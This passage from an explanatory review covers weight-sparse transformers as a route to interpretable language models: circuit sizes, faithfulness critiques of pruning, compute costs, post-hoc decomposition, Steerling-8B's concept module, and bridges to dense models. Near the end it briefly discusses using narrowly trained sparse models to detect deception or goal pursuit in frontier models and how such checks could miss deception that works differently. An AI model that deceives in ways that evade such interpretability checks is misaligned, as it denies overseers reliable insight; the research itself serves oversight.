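A wider model with the same L0 can do everything a narrower one can, since it can leave the extra channels unused. Gao and colleagues point out that it also has more freedom in where to put its nonzero weights. Specifying the positions of a million nonzero weights takes about 4.7 million bits if there are 10 million possible positions, and about 11.4 million bits if there are a billion. The monosemantic network in the million-AND example also stored information this way, in which inputs connect to each neuron.

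This evidence fits the explanation that features stop sharing neurons when they have room, but it is indirect. The circuits could also be smaller because the model uses a simpler method for the task, with as many features on each neuron as before.

Models with smaller circuits don't always score better on other measures of interpretability. Gao and colleagues also tested whether they could replace every node in a circuit with a two-valued switch. A node that works as a switch is easier to explain because the strength of its activation doesn't matter. The results were noisy, but wider models at the same L0 tended to do better on this test too. Raising L0 at a fixed total size also tended to help, even though it makes circuits larger. With too few connections, a node may have to carry more information in the strength of its activation.

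Training on more text had a mixed effect too. It lowered the loss, but the circuits generally became larger.

Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, which makes them hard to scale up. The improvement with width was therefore measured in small models trained only on Python, using tasks that need only a few steps.

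### How much sharing remains

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully monosemantic, especially for more complex tasks. Concepts are often still spread across several nodes, and those nodes also serve other functions, though much less than in dense models. The bracket detector is a mild case because it uses three channels for one property.

They suggest two explanations. One is that the models are still too narrow, with thousands of units per layer, while sparse autoencoders often have millions. If the models have more useful features than units, the allocation rule of Scherlis and colleagues predicts some sharing even when extra neurons add nothing to L0. Sharing should then keep declining as the models get wider.

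The other explanation is that a little superposition across small groups of nodes may be inherently useful, however wide the model is. A possible example is in the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, where the last polysemantic neurons worked as a group even though spare neurons were available. If large models also benefit from such groups, some mixing would remain at any width, and removing it would raise the loss.

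The published experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. The improvement with width favours the first, but Gao and colleagues haven't tested widths close to those of sparse autoencoders. They also mention that weight sparsity may need to be combined with other constraints, such as dividing a layer into experts.

To Gao and colleagues, nodes chosen at random from one of the models seemed "somewhat interpretable". This is weak evidence, because the model had few complex concepts to represent. The training rule was also designed to leave every neuron and attention channel with at least four nonzero weights, so that fewer of them would stop working. Gao and colleagues suspect that this kept some irrelevant neurons working and made random nodes look less monosemantic. OpenAI says that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

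### Testing individual weights

A circuit shows what a unit does in one task, but the same unit may do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore tested individual weights in the neuron layers on general text rather than on a chosen task. They checked whether a short description could identify the inputs on which a weight matters.

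They set one weight to zero, ran the model on text and recorded where its predictions changed. They then gave the most affected passages to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote up to 100 small Python functions. Each function looks at a token and its neighbours and returns true or false. For one weight in a model by Gao and colleagues, the best function checks whether the token is "import" or "from".

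Let CE₀ be the loss of the intact model and ΔCE the rise in loss when the weight is zero everywhere. To score a function f, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim restored the weight only where f is true and measured the loss again, as CE_f. The recovery is

recovery(f) = 1 − (CE_f − CE₀)/ΔCE

They also calculated the inverse, which is the same quantity with the weight restored only where f is false. The score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 − inverse. The function for "import" and "from" has a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%, so the weight matters almost exclusively at those two words. A weight passes if its score is at least 0.75 and its function is true for no more than half of all tokens. Because of this limit on tokens, a function that was true at random could score at most about 0.5.

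A function might fit quirks of the text that the language model saw. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore tested each function on other text, and then on ten further samples. They called a weight robustly interpretable only if its average score over those ten samples passed and was reliably above chance.

| Model | Passes on the original text | Passes on one new text | Robustly interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
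| Sparse model by Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on children's stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, dense, 70 million parameters | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

All rates are shares of the nonzero weights in the samples. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, the abstract of a conference version, reports only the looser rates, 17–35% for the sparse models and 5–9% for the dense ones. The stricter test lowers all the rates but widens the relative gap between sparse and dense models. The fairest comparison is between the two models trained on stories, because they share their training text, and their rates differ about sixfold.

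In the sparse models, roughly a quarter of the weights with the largest effect on the loss were robustly interpretable. The dense models had very few weights with such large effects, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. A dense model's computation is spread over many small weights, so removing one changes little. Part of the gap between the sparse and dense models may therefore reflect how concentrated the effects are rather than how many meanings each weight has.

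A weight with a clear description also doesn't imply a neuron with one meaning. One neuron in the model by Gao and colleagues responds to numbers. The descriptions of its nine nonzero input weights include single digits, two-digit numbers and three-digit numbers, which together make up one sensible feature.

A neuron in the sparse story model is less clearly specialised. It appears to detect verbs of speech, such as "whispered" and "announced". Of its 20 strongest input weights, six raise its activation at verbs of speech, and three lower it at verbs of thought, such as "believed". Seven respond to commas and full stops, and the other four have narrower roles. Excluding verbs of thought is part of detecting verbs of speech, but the descriptions of the weights aren't enough to tell whether the response to punctuation is also part of it or a second function.

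At least 85% of the nonzero weights in each model failed the robust test. Some of these failures come from the test itself, because its functions can check nearby tokens but can't easily express a property such as "this phrase refers to a person". For one weight connected with closing strings, the best function that used only the current token scored −0.98. When the function could also use the previous eight tokens, the score rose to 0.83. Stronger language models also raised the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, though the order of the four models stayed the same. The true share of interpretable weights is therefore probably higher than the test found. The test identifies only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

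### Whether the circuits match the model

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) questioned whether the pruned circuits show how the full model works. He trained two-layer models on simple stories, one dense and three sparse, and extracted circuits for three language tasks. In the first, the model completes "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". In the second, it completes sentences such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged" with "him" or "her". In the third, it chooses between a full stop and a question mark.

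Drori largely reproduced the main result. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. Drori counted nodes rather than edges, so the difference on the pronoun tasks isn't simply due to dense models having more edges between the same nodes.

Gao and colleagues froze deleted nodes at their average activation, but he set them to zero because this usually gave much smaller circuits. Four tests then suggested that the circuits were misleading.

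Drori first invented a nonsense task in which the sentence must continue with "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy. This was larger than the circuit for the real pronoun task, which needed about ten nodes, but there was no reason to expect the model to contain a circuit for the nonsense task at all. Pruning can choose from about 10⁸⁷ sets of 30 nodes out of 10,000, and some of these sets may produce a behaviour that the full model never shows.

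Next he compared attention patterns. In the full model, one head attends strongly from the end of the sentence to the name, but in the pruned circuit it attends equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the remaining values were large only at names, so an even average picked up little else. The pruned circuit therefore left out an important step in how the full model finds the name.

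In the third test, some nodes had different meanings in the pruned circuit and the full model. In the pruned circuit, one node distinguishes questions from statements, and the circuit uses it to lower the score of the question mark. In the full model, the node's activation at the end of a sentence doesn't predict whether the sentence is a question. Someone who inspected only the circuit would give the node a clear label that is wrong for the full model.

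The last test used slightly different sentences from those used for pruning. In the pruning examples for the second task, the two people always had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore choose the right pronoun either by matching it to the first name or by a shortcut, choosing the opposite gender to the second name. The full model got 81% of sentences right when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the shortcut. Drori ran pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of these circuits used only the shortcut and failed almost completely on the new sentences.

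He suspected that the model's final LayerNorm was part of the cause. If pruning removes most of the activity, the LayerNorm greatly amplifies what is left, and a node with a tiny influence in the full model can determine the answer. When he fixed the LayerNorm's scale at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger but not reliably more faithful. They handled the new sentences better in one model and worse in another.

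Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, not that sparse training is. He also thinks that freezing nodes at their average might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she". In the discussion that followed, one reader who had run similar experiments had generally found the opposite, that freezing nodes at their average gave smaller circuits than setting them to zero, but found the examples of nodes with changed roles convincing. Drori's criticism therefore applies most directly to circuits from his own version of the method.

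Gao and colleagues had already said that mean ablation is an imperfect test and that their circuits fall short of a stricter standard, causal scrubbing. It requires that an irrelevant node's activation be replaceable with any value it takes on other text, and that values with the same supposed meaning be interchangeable. Deleting the circuit shows that its nodes matter to the full model, but a node can matter while doing something different from its role in the circuit.

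The bracket circuit has better support than most because it correctly predicted new failures of the full model. Drori's shortcut circuits would have failed such a test. Without a similar check for each of the 20 tasks, it is unclear how much of the 16-fold size difference would remain if every circuit had to be faithful.

The difficulty extends beyond sparse models. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* examined three well-known circuits in transformers and found that their faithfulness scores depended heavily on how researchers removed the nodes outside the circuit. Two of the circuits were much less faithful than first reported.

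Another reply to Drori proposed a harder test, in which an adversary tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which of the supposedly irrelevant nodes to remove. Without an adversary, removing many nodes at once can give almost any result, because one can choose nodes whose effects cancel out. A circuit that survives the test can't depend on a convenient combination of deletions. The adversary would have to make the same choice for a whole batch of inputs, since otherwise it could exploit random noise to defeat even a faithful circuit. Nobody has yet reported whether sparse models still have smaller circuits than dense ones under this test. The single-weight study avoids the problem of cancelling effects because it removes only one weight at a time from an otherwise intact model.

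## Whether models built to be interpretable can compete

Gao and colleagues estimate that their weight-sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Korznikov and colleagues limited how many neurons fire in a small model, and the overhead was far smaller, at about eight times the width.

A scaling law, which predicts a model's loss from its training compute, can be used to estimate this handicap. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the company Guide Labs fitted one to small ordinary transformers. The lowest loss for a given amount of compute was proportional to compute to the power −0.060, so doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 4%. By this formula, a model that uses its compute 100 times less efficiently would have a loss about 32% higher than an ordinary model trained with the same compute,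 and one that uses it 1,000 times less efficiently would have a loss about 51% higher.

### Why sparse models cost so much

Gao and colleagues trained their models with ordinary dense matrix operations. A model with one nonzero weight in 1,000 therefore did about 1,000 multiplications for every useful one.

Skipping the zeros would save less than this suggests. GPUs, the chips that train most language models, get their speed from tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on its tensor cores and about 60 trillion on its other cores. Weight-sparse training leaves the nonzero weights scattered irregularly. At this sparsity, a block of 128 by 256 weights would contain about 33 nonzero weights, so the chip can rarely skip an entire block.

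The slower cores can skip individual zeros. Judging by peak speeds, they should be faster than the tensor cores when fewer than 6% of the weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that they were faster only below 1%, so one scattered weight takes about as long to process as 100 weights in a dense matrix. If a sparse model needs about as many nonzero weights as an equally capable dense model has in total, it would take about 100 times as long to run on these cores as the dense model would on tensor cores.

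GPUs also support a regular pattern of zeros, with at least two in every group of four weights. This can at most double the speed, and the gain was generally smaller in the team's tests.

Gao and colleagues conclude that irregular zeros make sparse models inherently less efficient than dense ones. In a dense multiplication, numbers move through a grid of arithmetic units in a fixed pattern. With irregular zeros, each weight needs its own route from memory to the unit that uses it, and wiring for every possible route takes up space on the chip. Even a chip designed for sparse models would therefore fit fewer arithmetic units into the same area. They don't estimate how close specialised hardware could bring sparse models to the efficiency of dense ones.

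Training has further overhead that better software might reduce. Each step involves three large multiplications per weight matrix, which compute the layer's output, the error signal for earlier layers, and the change to each weight. Sparse weights reduce the computation only for the first two, because the weight changes come from multiplying activations by error signals, and both are dense. Even if everything else took no time, a training step would take about a third as long as it does with dense weights.

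Nearly all of these weight changes are wasted, because the program sets most weights back to zero after each step. It can't skip the wasted changes, because it chooses which weights to keep by their size after the change. Gao and colleagues suggest approximating this choice or spreading it over many steps.

The optimiser also keeps two running averages for every weight, including the zeros. For a model with a billion nonzero weights among a trillion, it stores two trillion numbers instead of two billion. When the team kept only the most important averages, the model trained noticeably worse.

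The slow transition from dense to sparse is another obstacle. If the number of nonzero weights falls linearly over the first half of training, about a quarter of the weights are nonzero on average over the whole run. Even a program that skipped every zero without overhead could then speed up training at most fourfold. A faster decline may solve much of this problem. Gao and colleagues reached similar final losses with schedules that drop steeply in the first few steps. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori used an exponential decline, which slightly improved the loss. With this schedule, an average of about 8% of the weights are nonzero over the training of his sparsest model.

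Some of the waste comes from the training method. Many neurons stop firing permanently, and Gao and colleagues suspect that their method searches inefficiently for the best pattern of connections. Choosing the largest weights and activations at every step also takes significant time, though they found a much faster way to do it. They used unusually small attention heads because the channels inside seemed easier to interpret, but small heads also slow the computation.

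Gao and colleagues believe the problems with weight changes, optimiser memory and the slow transition can be solved. They put off solving them so that they could run experiments quickly, but they doubt that anyone can build much larger sparse models without doing so. There seems to be room for improvement, since Drori's version of the code trained about three times as fast as OpenAI's in his tests.

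Software for irregular zeros is improving too. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models with Moderately Unstructured Sparse Weight Matrices* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when about half of a model's weights are zero, no earlier sparse program could beat a dense one on a GPU. Its method ran models up to 1.41 times as fast as an earlier sparse system. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) reports over 99% sparsity in the neuron layers with a negligible effect on performance, and describes GPU programs that turned this sparsity into faster computation. Both teams were trying to make models more efficient, not more interpretable, so their gains don't show how much a model would lose if each unit had only one meaning.

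### The price of a sparse GPT-3

Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10²³ operations. At 100 to 1,000 times the compute, a sparse model of the same ability would take 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing in AI, estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 and about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok-3. A sparse GPT-3 would therefore take between about 1.5 times the compute of GPT-4 and 60% of the compute of Grok-3.

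A few companies could afford to train a sparse model, but it would only be as capable as the models of 2020. Training a sparse model as capable as Grok-3 would take 5 × 10²⁸ to 5 × 10²⁹ operations, so Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to train frontier models this way.

The estimate assumes that the penalty for sparsity stays the same as models grow. Gao and colleagues measured it in small models trained on Python code, and nobody knows whether it would be larger or smaller for a model trained on general text. Developers can also reach GPT-3's ability with less compute than OpenAI needed in 2020, which would lower the total.

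### Decomposing a finished model

Post-hoc decomposition avoids most of this cost by leaving the dense model unchanged. A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activations x and computes a longer list of features,

f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

where g is a simple function such as ReLU, and W_enc, b_enc and b_pre come from training. A second matrix then rebuilds x from the few features that are active. A transcoder works similarly, but imitates the computation of a neuron layer instead of copying its activations.

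The rebuilt activations never exactly match the originals. If researchers run the model on the rebuilt activations, its predictions can get worse, raising its loss. If they add the missing part back, the predictions stay the same, but the explanation is incomplete because it contains an error term that nobody can interpret.

Autoencoders also take compute, because researchers have to train a separate one for each layer they want to read and would have to keep updating them to follow a model through its training. This still takes much less compute than training the model itself with 100 times the usual amount.

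Even a complete set of features may be hard to use. According to an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's venue for interpretability research, a perfect set of features would still have interference weights because the features share the residual stream. Gao and colleagues make a related criticism of earlier work with autoencoders, which produced circuits with thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges.

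A decomposition can also predict a model's output correctly while misrepresenting how the model computes it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write directly to many later layers. Suppose a model uses feature A to compute B and then uses B to compute its answer. A cross-layer transcoder can let A contribute directly to the answer, which gives the same output but leaves out B. In a toy model with known circuits, the usual penalties on active features encouraged this, since shortcuts need fewer active features. Preliminary evidence suggests similar discrepancies in real language models, where different types of transcoder sometimes gave sharply different explanations of the same behaviour.

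### Using the neurons that are already there

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary neurons can be as useful as autoencoder features for tracing circuits. They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, a dense language model, using sentences that test subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has".

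They estimated how much each unit contributes to this preference, kept the units with the largest contributions and froze all the others at their averages. Their measure of success is

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the average difference between the scores of the right and wrong verbs. M is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit's units free to vary, and ∅ is the model with all the units frozen. A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full preference. They also froze only the circuit, which should remove the preference if the circuit contains everything that matters.

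About 200 neurons did almost perfectly on both tests, roughly the same number as with autoencoder features. The model has about 460,000 neurons, but a neuron used at two positions in a sentence counts twice toward the 200.

Two changes account for the difference from earlier studies. Those studies usually examined a layer's output after the outgoing weights had mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues examined the neurons' activations before this mixing, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also estimated each neuron's contribution more accurately. Their method replaces every nonlinear step in the model with a linear one that gives the same result on the current input. The slope of this simplified model measures how strongly a neuron affects the score. Multiplying the slope by the change in the neuron's activation between two contrasting sentences gives the estimate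 of its contribution.

Small groups of neurons also represented intermediate steps. When the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city, some groups represented the state, and changing their activations changed the model's answer.

This approach needs no extra training and has no reconstruction error. But finding a small circuit for one task doesn't show that each of its neurons has only one meaning. The citations-and-Korean neuron could belong to a small circuit for citations and to another for Korean. The tests also leave attention working normally, so the 200 neurons explain only part of how the model matches verbs to subjects.

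The circuits may be less faithful than their scores suggest. Drori found that freezing many units at once produces almost any desired result, and one reader of his post suspected, without having checked, that recent work on neurons might have the same problem. The risk is probably smaller here, because Arora and colleagues rank neurons by their estimated effect in the full model instead of searching for the set with the best score.

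### Splitting neurons without changing the model

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, split polysemantic neurons into several subunits that always add up to the original. The method works on image models and has four steps:

1. Find the image regions that activate the neuron most strongly.
2. For each region, multiply the neuron's incoming weights by the activations they receive, which shows how much each unit in the previous layer contributed.
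3. Group regions with similar contributions. Each group should represent one concept.
4. Create a subunit for each group and divide the incoming weights among them. If a unit in the previous layer matters mainly to one group, that group's subunit gets the whole weight. If there is no clear winner, the subunits share the weight equally.

Suppose a neuron has a weight of 4 from a dog detector, 3 from a violin detector and 2 from an edge detector that responds to both dogs and violins. The neuron is split into a dog subunit with weights (4, 0, 1) and a violin subunit with weights (0, 3, 1). These add up to the original weights, (4, 3, 2). The rest of the network receives the subunits' sum, so its predictions don't change.

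The method requires no labels or additional training, though the extra subunits need storage and computation. Bağcı and colleagues report that the subunits are at least as monosemantic as those from the best existing methods in several models, including DINOv2, a widely used image model. They also used individual subunits to steer a model that describes images.

Splitting neurons this way helps people see why a neuron fired, but later layers still receive only the sum of the parts, so the neuron's output doesn't distinguish a dog from a violin any better than before. The network keeps whatever capacity it saved by sharing the neuron, along with the interference.

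The method also assumes that different concepts reach the neuron through different units in the previous layer. If those units are polysemantic themselves, two concepts may arrive through the same units and end up in one subunit. The method forms its groups only from the strongest activations, so it could miss meanings that appear at weaker activations, like those Elhage and colleagues worried about in their softmax linear units.

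### An 8-billion-parameter model with built-in concepts

Guide Labs took a different approach in Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. It has an ordinary dense transformer, followed by a module that rewrites the transformer's final state h as a sum of concepts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

Here k̂ is the sum of the active concepts from a library with human-readable labels, û is the sum of the active concepts that the model discovered during training, and ε is the part not captured by either set of concepts. The model scores each possible token by multiplying h̄ by a matrix, so every score is a sum of contributions from individual concepts and ε.

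Guide Labs says in its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), that the model performs "within range" of models trained on two to seven times as much data. The company's technical report puts training compute at 7.6 × 10²² operations, about a quarter of GPT-3's. Training took about three weeks on 320 GPUs.

The module accounts for a small share of a large model's parameters. Its size grows in proportion to the model's width, while the transformer's size grows with the number of layers times the square of the width. The module's share is about 89% in a model with 10 million parameters, but about 4% in Steerling-8B.

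Guide Labs trained small models with and without the module to measure its effect on loss. Some generate text one token at a time, like most language models. Others use diffusion to fill in blocks of hidden tokens, as Steerling-8B does. The table shows how loss falls with compute and an estimate of the loss that would remain in an infinitely large model trained on unlimited data, with 90% confidence intervals.

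| Type of model | Exponent for compute | Estimated remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| One token at a time, ordinary | −0.060 | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| One token at a time, with concepts | −0.070 | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion, ordinary | −0.053 | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion, with concepts | −0.072 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

(The two types measure loss differently, so only models of the same type are comparable.)

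Guide Labs concludes that the module reduces performance by a small, fixed amount at every scale. But if the measured trends continued, models with the module would eventually outperform ordinary ones, which seems unlikely. The company attributes these models' steeper improvement partly to the smallest ones, in which the concept library takes up most of the parameters and makes the loss unusually high. The confidence intervals are also very wide. The results are encouraging, but they can't establish how much the module hurts performance at 8 billion parameters. Steerling-8B's loss was 2.72, somewhat worse than the 2.61 that the company's formula predicted.

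The remainder ε gives more direct evidence that making a model interpretable can reduce its capability. Removing ε would have forced every prediction to go through the concepts, but when Guide Labs tested this at a smaller scale, the model became so much less capable that the company kept the remainder. In Steerling-8B, ε accounts for about 12% of the total contribution to token scores, measured by absolute size. The other 88% includes the concepts that the model learned on its own, which don't come with human labels.

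The concepts also still interfere with one another's tokens. When Guide Labs suppressed a concept for academic and commercial publishing by subtracting its direction, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, because their directions were partly opposite to the concept's. The company fixed this by lowering only the scores of related words. A model with more concepts than dimensions can't make all the concepts' directions perpendicular, although *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes the module as avoiding superposition because each concept has its own direction.

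A commenter in a forum thread titled *Steerling-8B* worried that training the model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The concepts do affect the token scores directly, since the scores are sums of their contributions. But their labels may not describe everything they do. A concept labelled "publishing" could also carry other information that helps with prediction. In the company's tests, a language model compared concepts' labels with the words they promoted and rated the match 3.77 out of 5 on average.

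Steerling-8B's transformer is still dense, and the module doesn't require the transformer's neurons to have one meaning each. The module shows which concepts influenced an output, but not how the transformer computed their relevance. Its low overhead therefore doesn't contradict the estimate for weight-sparse models, in which every step of the computation has to be readable.

### Small models as specimens

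In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the need to pretrain a special model "a downside of our approach". The team accepts this downside to get cleaner circuits, and Gao doesn't present weight sparsity mainly as a way to build models that people would use.

Gao's main goal is to build a moderately large model that people can fully understand. He and his colleagues think that fully interpreting even a model at the level of GPT-3 could greatly help develop a general theory of cognition. They compare such models to the organisms biologists study in the lab. If the same kinds of circuits appear in sparse and dense models of all sizes, researchers could learn to recognise them in a sparse model and then look for them in a frontier model. For this purpose, the sparse model doesn't need to compete with commercial models, and its high running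 cost matters less because only researchers use it.

The evidence that sparse and dense models work alike is still limited. Gao and colleagues found that both tend to predict the same tokens poorly, and that their losses correlate about as strongly as those of two dense models trained from different random starting points. But some tokens are hard for any model to predict because the text gives few clues, so similar losses don't necessarily mean similar circuits. Both kinds of model also make mistakes on long nested lists, which is better evidence, though it concerns only one circuit.

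The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Gao and colleagues' AI Alignment Forum post, asked how the method could scale to larger circuits, since a model's high-level goals and principles presumably involve much more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge in their paper that circuits for complex behaviour would be extremely large even under optimistic assumptions, and that people might need automated tools to understand them. They also consider it possible that capable models do some things in ways that have no simple description. In that case, more compute wouldn't make a model built to be interpretable fully understandable.

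So far, researchers have studied weight-sparse models only at small sizes. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses them to study how conclusions about circuits depend on the method used to extract the circuits. Its main comparisons involve a dense model and one with 75% of its weights equal to zero, which is much less sparse than the models of Gao and colleagues.

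### Bridges to dense models

Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain an existing dense model. They trained a sparse model alongside the dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations before every attention and neuron layer. Each bridge has an encoder that converts dense activations into sparse ones and a decoder that does the reverse. Each bridge resembles a sparse autoencoder whose features are the channels of a working model.

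The bridges are trained to translate accurately between the dense and sparse models, but the two models also have to be interchangeable. For example, if the first three layers of the dense model process the text and a bridge passes the result to the sparse model for the remaining layers, the final prediction should match that of the full dense model. The same has to hold when the text starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one. Ideally, any combination of sparse and dense layers would work. A four-layer transformer has four attention layers and four neuron layers, so there are 2⁸ = 256 combinations, but Gao and colleagues trained only on those with a single switch between models.

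They then tested whether changing one readable channel in the sparse model would have the expected effect on the dense model. They measured how the channel's activation differed between two versions of a prompt, used the bridge to translate this difference into the dense model's activations, and added the translated difference there at strengths from 0 to 1.

One test involved closing a string with the matching quotation mark. The team gave the dense model a string that began with a double quote and changed the model's activations to indicate a single quote. The probability that it would close the string with a single quote rose steeply.

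The other test used lines of code that begin with "while True" or "return True". The first kind ends in a colon and the second in a new line. In the sparse model, one channel is strongly negative on lines that begin with "if", "while" or "except", all of which need a colon. When the team translated a change in this channel to the dense model, a colon became more likely after "return True", but the effect was weaker. They interpret this as partly editing how the dense model represents the type of line.

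These results show that some channels in the sparse model correspond to directions that influence the dense model, but the dense model may normally compute its answer through a different circuit. A direction can change an output even if the model makes little use of it on ordinary text. Both models also had only four layers, and both tasks had only two possible answers.

Bridges don't remove the extra compute that sparsity requires either. To explain everything a frontier model does, the sparse model would need similar abilities and therefore far more compute than the frontier model.

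### Narrow uses and the question of adoption

To reduce the compute needed, Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model only on text related to an important behaviour, such as deception, refusing requests or pursuing goals. This would explain only part of the frontier model, but it could support a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

Choosing the right text is difficult. Drori's shortcut circuits worked on the sentences he used to find them but failed on slightly different ones. A sparse model trained on known examples of deception could similarly miss deception that works differently. Safety cases need evidence about unusual situations, which narrow training data is least likely to cover.

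A large relative increase in compute can also be acceptable when a small model can do the task. If a dense model with 10 million parameters is enough, a sparse version that needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute would use about as much as a dense model with 1 to 10 billion parameters, a size companies routinely run. An interpretable version may therefore already be practical for high-stakes decisions that a small model can make well. It is unclear how many such decisions there are, and the tasks that worry safety researchers most tend to involve much more capable models.

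One can argue that developers will not adopt an interpretable design for general-purpose models if it needs much more compute. A developer that used 100 times as much compute for the same ability would fall behind its competitors, and it would need extra compute again every time someone used the model. Even a developer that cared about interpretability would have reason to choose a method that explained less but used less compute. On this view, only designs that add almost no overhead, such as Steerling-8B's module if the company's estimate is right, could become widely used.

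This argument assumes that customers won't pay for readability and regulators won't require it. A rule that applied to all developers would remove the competitive disadvantage, but they would still need the extra compute. At 100 to 1,000 times the compute, nobody could train a weight-sparse model as capable as a frontier model, so requiring weight sparsity would amount to banning frontier models.
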